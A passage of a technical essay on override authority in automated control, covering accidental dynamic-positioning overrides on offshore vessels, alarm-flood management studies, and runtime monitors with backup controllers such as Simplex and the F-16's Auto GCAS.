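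Fourteen reports in seventeen years is fewer than one a year, but the true number may be higher because companies report to IMCA voluntarily and NOPSEMA's search was preliminary. The five incidents involving notebooks are stronger evidence against the company's rating than the total is, because the rating assumed that an accident would take a rare combination of factors, and people often put notebooks on desks. Hadfield cites a later IMCA count of nine similar incidents from 2015 to 2017, six with double-push buttons and three with single-push buttons. These counts don't show which kind is safer, because we don't know how many vessels have each.

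Requiring a double press guards against a single knock, but it can still fail. In one case that IMCA describes, a radio handset probably fell or rested on the "Standby" button and registered as two almost simultaneous taps. No alarm sounded, and the crew could not reproduce the effect.

An alarm flood can cause an accidental override, as well as making a deliberate one harder to judge. In IMCA's *Inadvertent act causes loss of DP, once again!* (2025), an operator on a vessel recovering scrap metal couldn't silence an alarm at one panel, so he tried another, which had frozen. There he pressed the "Take" button next to "Silence", and the vessel went into manual lever mode. "Take" needed a double press, but people on that bridge sometimes pressed several times to silence an alarm. The vessel moved 10 metres out of control, and the crew took two minutes to recover it, according to IMCA's *Handling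 alarms on the bridge* (2025).

IMCA's *Button trouble* (2024) describes an incident involving a manual override button that a vessel's owners had added to the bridge during an upgrade. Someone inadvertently activated the button while the vessel was laying cable in a wind farm. Six thrusters dropped out of DP, the tension in the cable pulled the vessel about 15 metres astern, and some 36 metres of cable was damaged. The crew recovered by returning the thrusters to DP one at a time. IMCA told owners to remove such single-action buttons or protect them properly. The incident fits the second argument, since this failure could not have happened without the added button.

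Such events have continued. In IMCA's *Think twice. Press once!* (2026), a crew member testing alarm reset buttons on the bridge wing pressed "Em Manual" by mistake. All the thrusters switched to manual mode and the vessel drifted 94.5 metres, damaging equipment. IMCA's *Watch what you are pressing* (October 2026) describes how the master of a class 2 vessel leaving a wind farm noticed that it was in backup mode and had to ask the bridge team and an electrician about it.

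Reactivating a ship's dynamic positioning (DP) system may not fully undo an accidental switch to standby. The DP computer needs time to rebuild its model of the forces on the ship, and until then it cannot hold position as well as before. IMCA's *Unintentional deactivation of the DP system* criticised the crew in one such case for allowing the system very little time to settle.

### How far the rules rely on operators

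The IMO guidelines treat an inadvertent act as a single fault if it is reasonably probable. A class 2 or 3 ship therefore does not meet them if a notebook on the console could switch the ship out of dynamic positioning (DP) and that accident is reasonably probable.

Designers have usually relied on the double press to comply. One manufacturer, in a 2018 letter that Hadfield summarises, said that the industry had accepted it as a barrier for decades, and left owners to decide whether to add another. NOPSEMA's survey of 28 vessels and drilling units in Australia found that 96% relied on it, although most also had some further protection. The dispute is over whether two presses count as one act or two. Two is a reasonable answer when someone has to find the right button and press it deliberately, but when a notebook or falling handset hits the button, or a person jabs at an alarm panel, both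 presses are part of the same mistake.

The rules also rely little on operators to rescue a ship. The relevant passages are in the Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance* (2012), written for drilling units. IMO's original guidelines called for transfer to redundant equipment to be automatic as far as possible, with minimal operator intervention. The rules of DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that certifies ships), allow crews to act to improve position keeping after a failure. But a design that needs the crew to start or restart generators or thrusters does not meet DNV's redundancy requirement.

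In practice, this limits the weather a ship may work in. If a ship can hold position in 25 knots of wind after the worst failure planned for, its limit is 25 knots, even if restarting one more thruster would let it hold in 32. The crew may restart the thruster if they can do it safely, but nobody should plan an operation that depends on it.

Yet the same guidance lists 19 faults and practices that require action by operators or engineers. When a thruster fails at full thrust, the others may push hard against it, which makes the faulty one difficult for the operator to identify. A wind sensor that wrongly reads high may need to be removed from the system quickly, before the ship drives off. If both control computers fail on a class 2 vessel, the operator has to use the joystick or the levers. The Society would prefer designers to remove the need for such actions, but it also warns that badly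 designed automatic protection can make thrusters and generators less reliable.

### How unreliable are operators?

Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation*, tried to put a number on operators' chances of failing to prevent or recover a loss of position in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. They used Petro-HRA, a method that starts from an error probability of 0.01 and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that helps or hinders the person:

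0.01 × 50 (time) × 25 (threat stress) × 15 (training) × 50 (displays) × 10 (attitudes to safety) × 0.5 (teamwork) = 46,875

The factors for task complexity, procedures and the working environment were all 1. Because the result exceeded 1, the maximum possible probability, the researchers treated failure as certain and concluded that the operator "cannot be seen as a barrier". They describe the estimate as very conservative.

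The estimate is not only conservative but comes from a method that predicts certain failure on almost any bridge, so it cannot be used to distinguish good bridges from bad ones. Operators do sometimes recover a ship, as the previous section showed. Yet the paper's lower values for time, stress and training still produce 625, and the result would be 1.25 even if the displays and attitudes were rated as neutral. The factors are more useful as a list of what to improve, with short response times and poor displays at the top.

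Hogenboom and colleagues also give milder advice than readers might expect from the paper's number, and they do not propose locking operators out. They compared the tasks in DP with an updated version of Fitts' list, a 1951 comparison of what people and machines each do better. They judged machines generally better at continuously holding position, and people better at improvising and exercising judgement. They want displays that show the system's reasoning and how risk is developing, so that operators can step in earlier. Where an operator would need to react faster than a person can, they recommend either avoiding the operation or adding automatic responses to drive-offs and drift-offs. Their evidence includes only four interviews, along with a manufacturer's manual and simulator observations, and they warn against applying the results directly to a particular ship.

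### Making override harder without losing it

One objection to restricting override is that a ship may have no way to recover when the automatic system fails. Several of the incidents above support this objection. After someone pressed "Em Manual" in the 2026 case, the master used the manual controls to slow the drift until the bridge team restored DP. After a power loss in IMCA's *All swept up*, another master took command and brought his vessel to a secure location. If both DP computers fail beside a platform and the manual controls are locked, the crew could lose the ship.

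Most of the proposed remedies keep manual control available, and the right one depends on whether people are pressing the button by accident or by choice. To prevent accidental presses, manufacturers and owners can fit a cover or require the operator to confirm the change on the screen. The manufacturers who replied to NOPSEMA also suggested voice messages that announce a change of mode, and a touch-screen confirmation that appears in a different place from the first press, which should stop operators from confirming by repeatedly jabbing the same spot, as they can with an ordinary double press. Some crews have a simpler remedy, a table or shelf on the operator's chair that keeps papers off the console. Lifting a cover takes perhaps a second. Reading and answering a confirmation box could take longer, especially during an alarm flood, but a crew with 40 seconds would still have time.

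A clear display of the current mode takes no authority away from the operator, and it would probably have saved most of the six minutes on the drilling rig. Such displays have been slow to arrive. In 2018, Hadfield knew of no improvement that directly met the need, although IMCA's *Unintentional selection of manual mode* (2018) mentions an upgrade that would warn the operator of a change in DP control status. One comment in NOPSEMA's survey was that a less experienced operator could easily miss the visual notice. An independent alarm can help, and IMCA's *Unintentional deselection of a DP control function* points out that some position references can raise one if the ship moves beyond a set limit.

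None of these safeguards would have stopped the operator of the supply vessel, who wanted manual control and would have lifted the cover and confirmed the change. A confirmation box would have helped only if it had warned that thrust was about to drop to zero. For such choices, IMCA recommends regular practice in changing modes and a better understanding of how the system behaves after a failure. Crews also need operating guidelines on when to stay in DP and when to leave failed machinery off, and they need to follow them.

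Engineers could instead change what happens at the moment of takeover. In what control engineers call bumpless transfer, manual control starts at the last thrust the automatic system was using, and the operator adjusts from there. (The smooth transfer in the IMO guidelines is to redundant equipment, not to a person.) Bumpless transfer would probably have kept the supply vessel off the platform. In a drive-off, however, that last thrust is pushing the ship away, and the operator wants to stop it. Setting the thrust to zero is right for a drive-off but dangerous for a ship holding its position against the weather, so no single default suits both.

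## The case for fixing the alarms first

Some people think companies should fix the alarms before debating who has the authority to override the system. Operators rely on screens and audible alarms to decide whether to take over. If one useful message is buried among forty useless ones, the decision will probably be poor, whoever has the right to make it. More training or a locked override button doesn't fix the alarms that caused the problem.

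An article from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, argues that people often put down to operator error what is really "alarm management failure". It reports that most failures come while operators are detecting or diagnosing a problem. People who know what to do but turn the wrong valve are much less common. (That may be less true of ships, given how many of the incidents in the previous section began with someone pressing the wrong button.)

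The article also suggests how much bad alarms increase risk. Plant hazard analysts typically assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, if the signal is clear and the action simple. With a poor alarm system, the failure rate can easily approach or exceed 50%. If a tank would overflow once every five years with nobody responding, it would overflow once every 50 years at a 10% failure rate and once every 10 years at 50%, even with the same operator on duty.

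*Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* (2015), a conference abstract, makes the related complaint that some plants count on the operator's response as a protection in their safety reviews, although that response may not work in an alarm flood. It adds that companies have dismissed competent operators who let equipment be damaged during a flood.

### Why operators ignore alarms

According to an AIChE article, a false-alarm rate of 25% is enough for operators to stop relying on the alarm system. The article calls this rational, since each response takes attention away from other work, and concludes that neither training nor discipline will change it.

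It explains the effect with signal detection theory, which treats the operator as someone trying to tell real faults from random noise. Suppose the evidence for a fault, combining alarms, readings and sounds, averages 0 in normal running and 2 during a real fault, and varies around each average with a standard deviation of 1. An operator who acts whenever the evidence exceeds 1 will respond to 16% of harmless episodes and miss 16% of real faults. After a month of false alarms, the same operator may wait until the evidence exceeds 2, which cuts needless responses to 2% but raises misses to 50%.

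Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, a problem that designers of monitors for learned controllers also face. To reduce both, designers have to make real faults easier to tell from noise. If real faults averaged 3 in the example, the operator with a threshold of 2 would still respond needlessly 2% of the time but would miss only 16% of faults. Designers can make faults easier to recognize by removing alarms that chatter on and off or have stood on the list for days, and by displaying related readings side by side. For instance, to check a high temperature at the top of a distillation column, an operator needs the column's other temperatures and its flows, which a plain alarm list does not show.

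### Milford Haven and a drillship

On 24 July 1994, explosions and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British regulator HSE, lists an excessive number of alarms among the failings and finds that they made the operators' response less effective. The control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. People tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

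A shutdown would have been an override, so this was a failure to intervene. Poor displays help explain it, but HSE also lists poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, so better alarms alone might not have been enough to prevent the accident.

Other investigators have found similar problems. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites the British investigation of the Buncefield fuel depot accident, where overlapping displays made some critical alarms hard to identify. It also cites the American report on the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, where false alarms were common.

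The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Drill Down, Issue #7* (2015) describes a near-miss on a drillship in the Gulf of Mexico in which alarms led directly to a mistaken override. The crew had closed off the well after detecting a kick, an inflow of fluid from the rock, and were pumping in heavy mud to control it. With the agreement of the dynamic positioning (DP) operator, a technician took a thruster offline for maintenance, which set off a series of alarms that the operator had to silence one by one. Reaching across the console, the operator double-pressed "Man", about 2 centimetres from "Silence", and put every thruster into manual control. The ship moved 4 metres, to within 1.5 metres of its yellow limit. An alarm then signalled the change of mode, the operator returned the thrusters to DP, and the ship was back on location within about a minute.

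The Coast Guard blamed the closeness of the buttons and the number of alarms. The button later got a cover, which addresses only the first cause. The operator learned nothing new from the thruster alarms, having just agreed to let the thruster go offline. If the system had suppressed those alarms during planned maintenance, nobody would have been reaching for the "Silence" button.

The alarm about the mode change, however, was useful. The drilling rig crew in the previous section had no such clear message and took six minutes to discover the same slip. Two incidents cannot settle much, but the difference is what people who want to fix the alarms first would expect.

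### Sjoborg and Statfjord A

When a crew has grown used to alarms, even a modest number can mislead them. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Petroleumstilsynet, investigated such a case in *Gransking av kollisjon mellom forsyningsfartøyet Sjoborg og Statfjord A* (2019). On 7 June 2019, the class 2 supply vessel *Sjoborg* lay on the weather side of the Statfjord A platform in a wind of 11 metres per second. At 01:04 two alarms reported a fault in the "B.O.S.S." system, apparently the one that protects the ship against blackouts. The person on watch in the engine control room did not think them critical. From 01:14 the crew repeatedly acknowledged DP alarms that kept coming back, until at 01:49 they entered a command to move the ship 6 metres ahead. Two of the three bow thrusters then stopped, and the ship drifted towards the platform.

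The trouble had started when faulty components, including a burnt port and a badly bent cable, disturbed the blackout safety system until its network failed. The main switchboard lost its frequency measurement, and a load-reduction mode came on that limited every thruster to 10–15% of its maximum output. The thrusters' speeds no longer matched the DP system's commands, and two thrusters shut down automatically.

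At about 01:50 the chief officer tried to take over part of the positioning by hand. A minute later the ship's mast hit a lifeboat station, and then its stern hit one of the platform's concrete shafts. The master reached the bridge, switched from DP to manual at about 01:53 and moved the ship slowly ahead, clear of the lifeboat station by 01:55. A hose had struck a deckhand in the face. The platform was short of lifeboats and sent 218 of its 276 people to other installations by helicopter.

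Petroleumstilsynet counts more than 20 DP alarms in the 45 minutes or so before the collision. That is an average of four or five every ten minutes, less than half the process industry's threshold for an alarm flood. The alarms may have come in bursts, and the ship had other alarms too, but the number does not seem to have been the main difficulty. The system's supplier reportedly attributed some of the frequent alarms to electrical noise that began when the ship received a new battery pack in spring 2018, so the crew had had about a year to get used to them. The investigators judged that the amount and frequency of alarms had affected how the crew interpreted them. This problem could also occur on a ship that met every numerical target for alarms.

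The crew had most of an hour to stop work and move away, though it is not clear when the thrusters lost power. By the time anyone tried to override the controller, the thrusters had little power left. A warning at 01:04 that the crew understood would probably have helped more than any authority they had to override the controller at 01:50.

Still, the alarms were only part of the cause. PSA's *Equinor Statfjord A investigation of collision by vessel*, the regulator's English summary, lists the direct causes as the lack of thrust and the choice of the weather side. Its two points for improvement concern compliance with operating guidelines and the handling of hoses. The vessel would probably have drifted clear if it had been on the sheltered side, even with a crew that ignored the same alarms.

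### Cutting down a list of 21 alarms

The hypothetical class 2 vessel from the first section, which lost its port switchboard and raised 21 alarms, illustrates what each remedy does. The alarms were 2 generator trips, 1 low voltage, 3 thruster stops, 9 further alarms from the stopped thrusters, 3 from a battery, a pump and a fan, 2 for high load on the starboard generators, and 1 warning from the consequence analysis.

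Most alarm programmes begin with rationalisation. Engineers review every alarm, keep it only if the operator needs to respond, and record its cause, its consequence, the right response and the time available. They might well delete the three "not ready for DP" alarms, which repeat what the thruster stops already show, leaving 18. But a running thruster can also leave DP because someone has pressed the wrong button, and then "not ready" may be the crew's only sign of it. A review that gives each alarm one fixed setting cannot allow for an alarm that is useless in one state of the ship and vital in another.

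*Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* criticizes one-time reviews on similar grounds. Plants that have tried them, some more than once, typically lower their average alarm rates, but a large majority see no real improvement during floods. A review can make floods worse because engineers set the alarms for a plant running at full rate. When a compressor trips, flows and pressures fall through those limits within minutes, and every alarm that follows is one the reviewers approved. This is plausible and fits the 2005 benchmarking study described earlier, which also pointed to upsets as the main difficulty. But the abstract gives no figures, and firms that sell software for changing alarms automatically would gain if plants believed one-time reviews fail, so the claim about a "large majority" needs data before anyone relies on it.

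Engineers can also rank alarms by how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it. AIChE says the easiest way to handle a flood is automatically suppressing low-priority alarms for a set period, which it expects to remove about 80% of the alarms. That would leave about four on the hypothetical ship.

Filtering alarms by fixed priority is dangerous because an alarm's importance changes with circumstances. High load on a starboard generator may be minor while the port generators can share it. Once the port switchboard is dead, a starboard overload could black out the whole ship. If the alarm still has its usual low priority, the filter will hide it when the crew most needs to see it.

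State-based alarming tries to solve this by changing the alarms to match the state of the plant. A rule for the hypothetical ship might hide the consequential alarms from equipment on any switchboard that has lost its voltage. This would remove the 9 further thruster alarms and the 3 from the battery, pump and fan, leaving 9 on the list. But a slightly different rule, one that hid the low oil pressure alarm whenever a thruster had stopped, would hide it even when a loss of oil had caused the stop.

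The system may also be wrong about the state of the plant. At Milford Haven, a suppression rule that used the position of the faulty control valve would have treated a shut valve as open.

Another remedy is to group alarms. If one line, "port switchboard lost", replaced the generator trips, the low voltage and the thruster stops, the list would shrink to four: that line, two high loads and the consequence warning. AIChE describes a simpler version, in which all the alarms from a distillation tower become a single alarm. Grouping by cause is more helpful to someone deciding whether to take over, but it works only for causes the engineers foresaw. A group can also hide a second, unrelated fault in the same equipment, and a general label may not give enough information to act on. The *Sjoborg*'s "B.O.S.S." alarms identified the system that had a fault, but did not indicate that the ship might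 lose thrust.

The last remedy is to automate the first response, so that the operator has fewer routine tasks and more time to look for the fault. DP systems already do some of this when they redistribute a stopped thruster's work among the others. On the *Sjoborg*, though, automatic load reduction caused much of the trouble. Reducing load makes sense when generators cannot meet demand, but here it followed the loss of a measurement. At 04:13 the crew reset the controllers for the blackout safety system and two generators, and power returned to normal, so the ship may have had enough power all along.

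All these remedies except deleting alarms put more software between a fault and the operator, and that software can fail too. On the *Sjoborg*, a technical failure and a programming error kept one critical alarm from reaching either the bridge or the engine control room. The investigators did not determine whether the alarm would have changed the outcome. A cautious designer would exempt a few alarms from every filter, such as those for loss of position and for a change of control mode, and keep suppressed alarms in a second list that the crew could open. A second list would not solve the problem on the supply vessel in the wave-train incident, where nobody opened the list that contained the vital alarm.

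### Testing alarm designs in simulators

Amazu and colleagues tested some of these remedies on a simulator they built of a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group saw every alarm in white and used procedures on paper. The second also used paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured yellow, orange or red by priority. The third had the coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an artificial intelligence (AI) system that suggested actions. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person dealt with three faults. In the hardest, a cooling failure set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor.

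The 2024 paper reports how much support people felt they had and leaves their performance for later. During the alarm flood, people with white alarms gave an average rating of 2.19 to the help they got in telling priorities apart, while people with coloured alarms and the same paper procedures gave 4.14. The scale apparently ran to 5, although the paper also mentions 7. The question almost guaranteed this difference, since the first group had no priorities to rate. The two groups' ratings of the alarm list did not differ significantly.

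*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulator's logs to compare what 87 of the participants did. Error rates did not differ detectably between the white and coloured alarm groups in the two milder scenarios. In the flood, people with coloured alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. If colour had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.034).

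The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers fitted two statistical models to the results, and the models' estimates of the chance of success in the flood differ a good deal:

| Model | White alarms | Coloured alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 |

A gain of 30 percentage points would be a strong argument for changing a control room, much stronger than a gain of 7. The researchers also ran 31 tests on these two groups, so we would expect one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance even if colour had no effect. One of the other differences was that people with coloured alarms set the cooling less accurately. The paper describes the coloured version as alarm rationalisation, but the two groups faced similar numbers of alarms in the flood, so the result is evidence about alarm priorities but not much evidence about removing or suppressing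 alarms.

The experiment's nearest measure of override was how long people took to switch a valve or a cooling system from automatic to manual. Colour made no detectable difference to this time in any scenario. The AI system shortened it in the milder scenarios, but not detectably in the flood. Because the procedure required the switch, the measure shows how quickly people followed an instruction, not how well they would judge whether to take over.

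Amazu and colleagues then tested whether they could predict from the logs who would fail. Their best model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for predicting success every time, and it identified 78% of the failures. The number of alarms was the most informative measure in that model, ahead of the scenario the person faced. The time taken to switch to manual did not help predict failure.

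The result for the number of alarms may be weaker support for fixing the alarms first than it looks, because someone who handles a fault badly lets more readings cross their limits, which sets off more alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the number partly reflects what operators do. When the researchers added people's own ratings of their workload and situation awareness to the logistic model, the number of alarms dropped out of it.

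Eleven working panel operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with about seven years' experience on average, took part in an earlier experiment for the Center for Operator Performance. The researchers describe it in *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (*Chemical Processing*, 2021), and a version also appeared in *Applied Ergonomics* in 2022. Each operator completed four simulator runs in random order. In every run, a refrigeration compressor had tripped and the operator had to isolate the plant. The operator also had to find a valve that stayed open when they tried to close it, although the display showed it as closed.

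The runs differed in two ways. The operator faced either about 250 alarms or, with state-based alarming, about 5. The operator also had to make either about 120 control moves without automation or about 8 with a program called safe park. After each run, the operator filled in a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers also added up the gas the plant burned off in its flare between the first alarm and when the operator found the valve.

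Safe park reduced both workload and flaring. Cutting the alarms from 250 to 5 also reduced workload substantially, but flaring stayed about the same. Flaring would probably have fallen if the shorter list had helped operators find the valve much sooner. Perhaps the list didn't help because the valve's display was wrong, and removing other alarms doesn't correct a false reading. The article also reports that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35–70%, but that range covers both remedies, so it doesn't show the effect of better alarms alone.

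Eleven people are too few to rule out a modest effect on flaring. The researchers had also told the operators that a valve would fail, so they were already looking for the fault. A real alarm flood might have hidden it, so the study could understate the value of a short list. The comparison may also favour safe park, because the plant had used upset automation for about 20 years and the five-alarm display was new. The authors also had an interest in the outcome. One is a human factors consultant who helped to found the Center, and another works in training at an ethylene producer.

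The study measured how operators handled an upset in which the compressor had already stopped. It did not test decisions about override, because nobody had to choose between leaving a controller on and taking over from it. On the only measure of what happened to the plant, the benefit came from having a program make the first hundred or so moves.

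## The case for an automatic monitor with a backup controller

Some engineers would go further than automating the first response to an upset and let a program decide when to remove the main controller. They argue that an operator whose ship is beside a platform may have 40 seconds, too little time to learn why a neural network is pushing the ship the wrong way. But engineers have months before the ship sails to work out how near the platform it may come, how fast and in what wind. They can build those limits into a runtime monitor that checks the ship every second or so and hands the thrusters to the backup controller while the ship can still stop.

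People who hold this view also apply it to human operators. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions in advance, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, so that factories and armed forces could replace control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why the usual safeguard, several computers that run the same program and vote, did not help. Every copy of the program contains the same errors. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the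 other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug.

They judged a controller only by what happened to the machine it controlled. A new controller could use any method and contain any error as long as the machine stayed within set limits. If it didn't, a trusted "safety unit" could take over. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer has to keep balanced on end. Audience members rewrote the control software while it was running and put in whatever bugs they liked. According to the report, their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. However, this was the developers' own demonstration, on a small, well-understood system that is easier to model than a ship in a storm.

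According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His later paper explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late, so the list always comes out sorted no matter who wrote the fast program.

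Controllers are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a thruster command is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the second one can handle.

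Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for systems that check a controller's commands as it works and replace or modify the unsafe ones.

### When to switch

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between a machine that has not yet broken a limit and one that can still avoid breaking it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is going to. The states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits form the safe set. For a car whose brakes slow it at a rate b, the safe set contains every state in which

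distance to the wall ≥ speed² / (2b)

The monitor has to switch while the machine is still in the safe set. Because it checks only at intervals, it also has to allow for what could happen before the next check. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the rule exactly. The monitor must switch to the backup if the main controller's next command could do either of two things:

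- bring the machine into an unsafe state before the next check
- leave it, at the next check, in a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

If neither can happen, the machine will still be recoverable at the next check, so the monitor can safely wait. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the machine is still in a state the backup can handle. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as the model and the measurements are right. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the monitor and the backup must also run correctly in every cycle.

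In an invented example, a 5,000-tonne supply vessel lies on the weather side of a platform and must not come within 5 metres of it. Its thrusters can push with 400 kilonewtons in any direction, and the weather pushes it towards the platform with 150 kilonewtons. The backup controller's only action is to apply full thrust away from the platform. That leaves a net force of 250 kilonewtons, enough to slow the vessel's approach by 0.05 metres per second every second.

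The monitor checks once a second and assumes the worst about the main controller, namely that it will apply full thrust towards the platform. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a margin of this kind, based on the fastest possible change between checks, as a common technique. With the weather's help, the ship would speed up by 0.11 metres per second every second. If the thrusters take 5 seconds to respond to the backup, the bad thrust could last 6 seconds in all. Ignoring water resistance, a ship closing at speed v needs this much room:

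room = 6v + (½ × 0.11 × 6²) + (v + 0.11 × 6)² / (2 × 0.05)

The first two terms give the distance covered before the backup takes effect, and the last gives the stopping distance from the speed reached by then.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Distance before the backup takes hold (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Monitor switches when separation falls below (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
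| 0.5 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 27.6 | 40.5 |

The last column includes the 5 metres of clearance. The monitor leaves the main controller in charge of a ship lying still 15 metres from the platform, but switches a ship closing at half a metre per second to the backup controller at 23.4 metres.

This calculation does not depend on what is wrong with the main controller. The monitor would switch at the same distance whether the network had met a swell unlike any in its training or a programmer had made a mistake. Unlike an operator reading an alarm list, it does not need to recognise the type of failure. Other designs look for statistical signs that a learned controller is failing. A monitor could also run during manual control. The same rule would then have applied to the supply vessel in the earlier section, which moved towards the platform after its operator chose manual and its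 thrust dropped to zero.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force already uses an automatic monitor to check human pilots' flying. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on F-16 fighters since late 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g (five times the force of gravity), and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path passes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre itself.

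Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the company that helped develop the system, the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. But at the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds, so he was very unlikely to have woken in time without the system.

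Sources give different counts of the aircraft and pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, all in F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The counts may come from different dates, and counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Lockheed Martin's figures don't include how often the system pulled up needlessly.

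The designers worried about needless pull-ups. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could prevent a collision, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

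Pilots can interrupt the system's manoeuvres or start one by hand, choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust it. So the strongest evidence for automatic monitors comes from a system that pilots can overrule. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the system is on every active F-22 and about two-thirds of F-16s. Work to expand and upgrade it continues, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

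Auto GCAS's record may not carry over well to ships. An aircraft about to hit the ground usually has empty sky above it, and the system can return control to the pilot within seconds. A ship may be connected to a well or a fuel hose, so driving it away could cause the damage the crew fears. For similar reasons, Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling. A ship's monitor that stayed off whenever a hose was connected would be off for much of the ship's time near a platform.

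### Tests with learned controllers

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of monitors on simulated road vehicles whose high-level commands contained random faults. When those commands were wrong, keeping the vehicle safe was not enough to keep it on its mission. A smaller test, in which a pretrained neural network chose the lane and speed, supported the same conclusion. A ship's monitor could have the same gap. If it checks only the distance to the platform, it will not react when the ship safely holds position over the wrong part of the seabed. Engineers would have to write down that limit as well.

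*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) tests a learned controller combined with a conventional one in a simulated aircraft. Across 1,000 trials with random starting speeds, angles and rates of rotation, two of the three controlled quantities ended, on average, within about 0.02 degrees of their targets. The trials did not add sensor faults. The design also blends the two controllers' commands, so the results provide little evidence about switching from one to the other.

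*Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) compares three controllers for a simulated drone, one of which has a filter that removes risky commands before the learned part can choose them. Each controller flew each scenario once, for 60 runs in total. Because the study compares complete controllers, a difference in their results would not show how much the filter contributed. With only one run per scenario, a difference could also be due to chance.

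These studies show that engineers can attach safeguards to learned controllers and test them systematically. The Auto GCAS record is much stronger evidence that a safeguard will work outside a simulator, where sensors fail and the model of the machine is never quite right.

### When the monitor reads the same bad sensors

A monitor can fail along with the controller if both use the same measurements. Suppose the supply vessel's satellite position drifts by 5 centimetres a second, as in the first section, and nobody notices for three minutes. The position is then wrong by 9 metres. If the error makes the platform seem farther away, a monitor that should switch to the backup at 23.4 metres will switch at 14.4 metres. A ship closing at half a metre per second may need almost 15 metres to stop, so it could hit the platform. The backup would also steer by the false position.

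The best reply is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a laser that measures the distance to the platform and does not feed the main controller. Engineers can also add what Hobbs and colleagues call integrity checks, which look for missing signals and readings outside a reasonable range. They warn that without these checks, a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. On Qantas Flight 72, computers similarly pushed the nose down because of false readings.

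Auto GCAS is therefore not supposed to act if a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but also removes the protection, possibly when the pilot most needs it. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a December 2023 accident in South Korea in which a combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight and navigation instruments. AFRL says Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning, and a monitor that got its position only from the failed unit would have failed too. The crash doesn't show that Auto GCAS was unavailable.

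### Weak backups and needless switches

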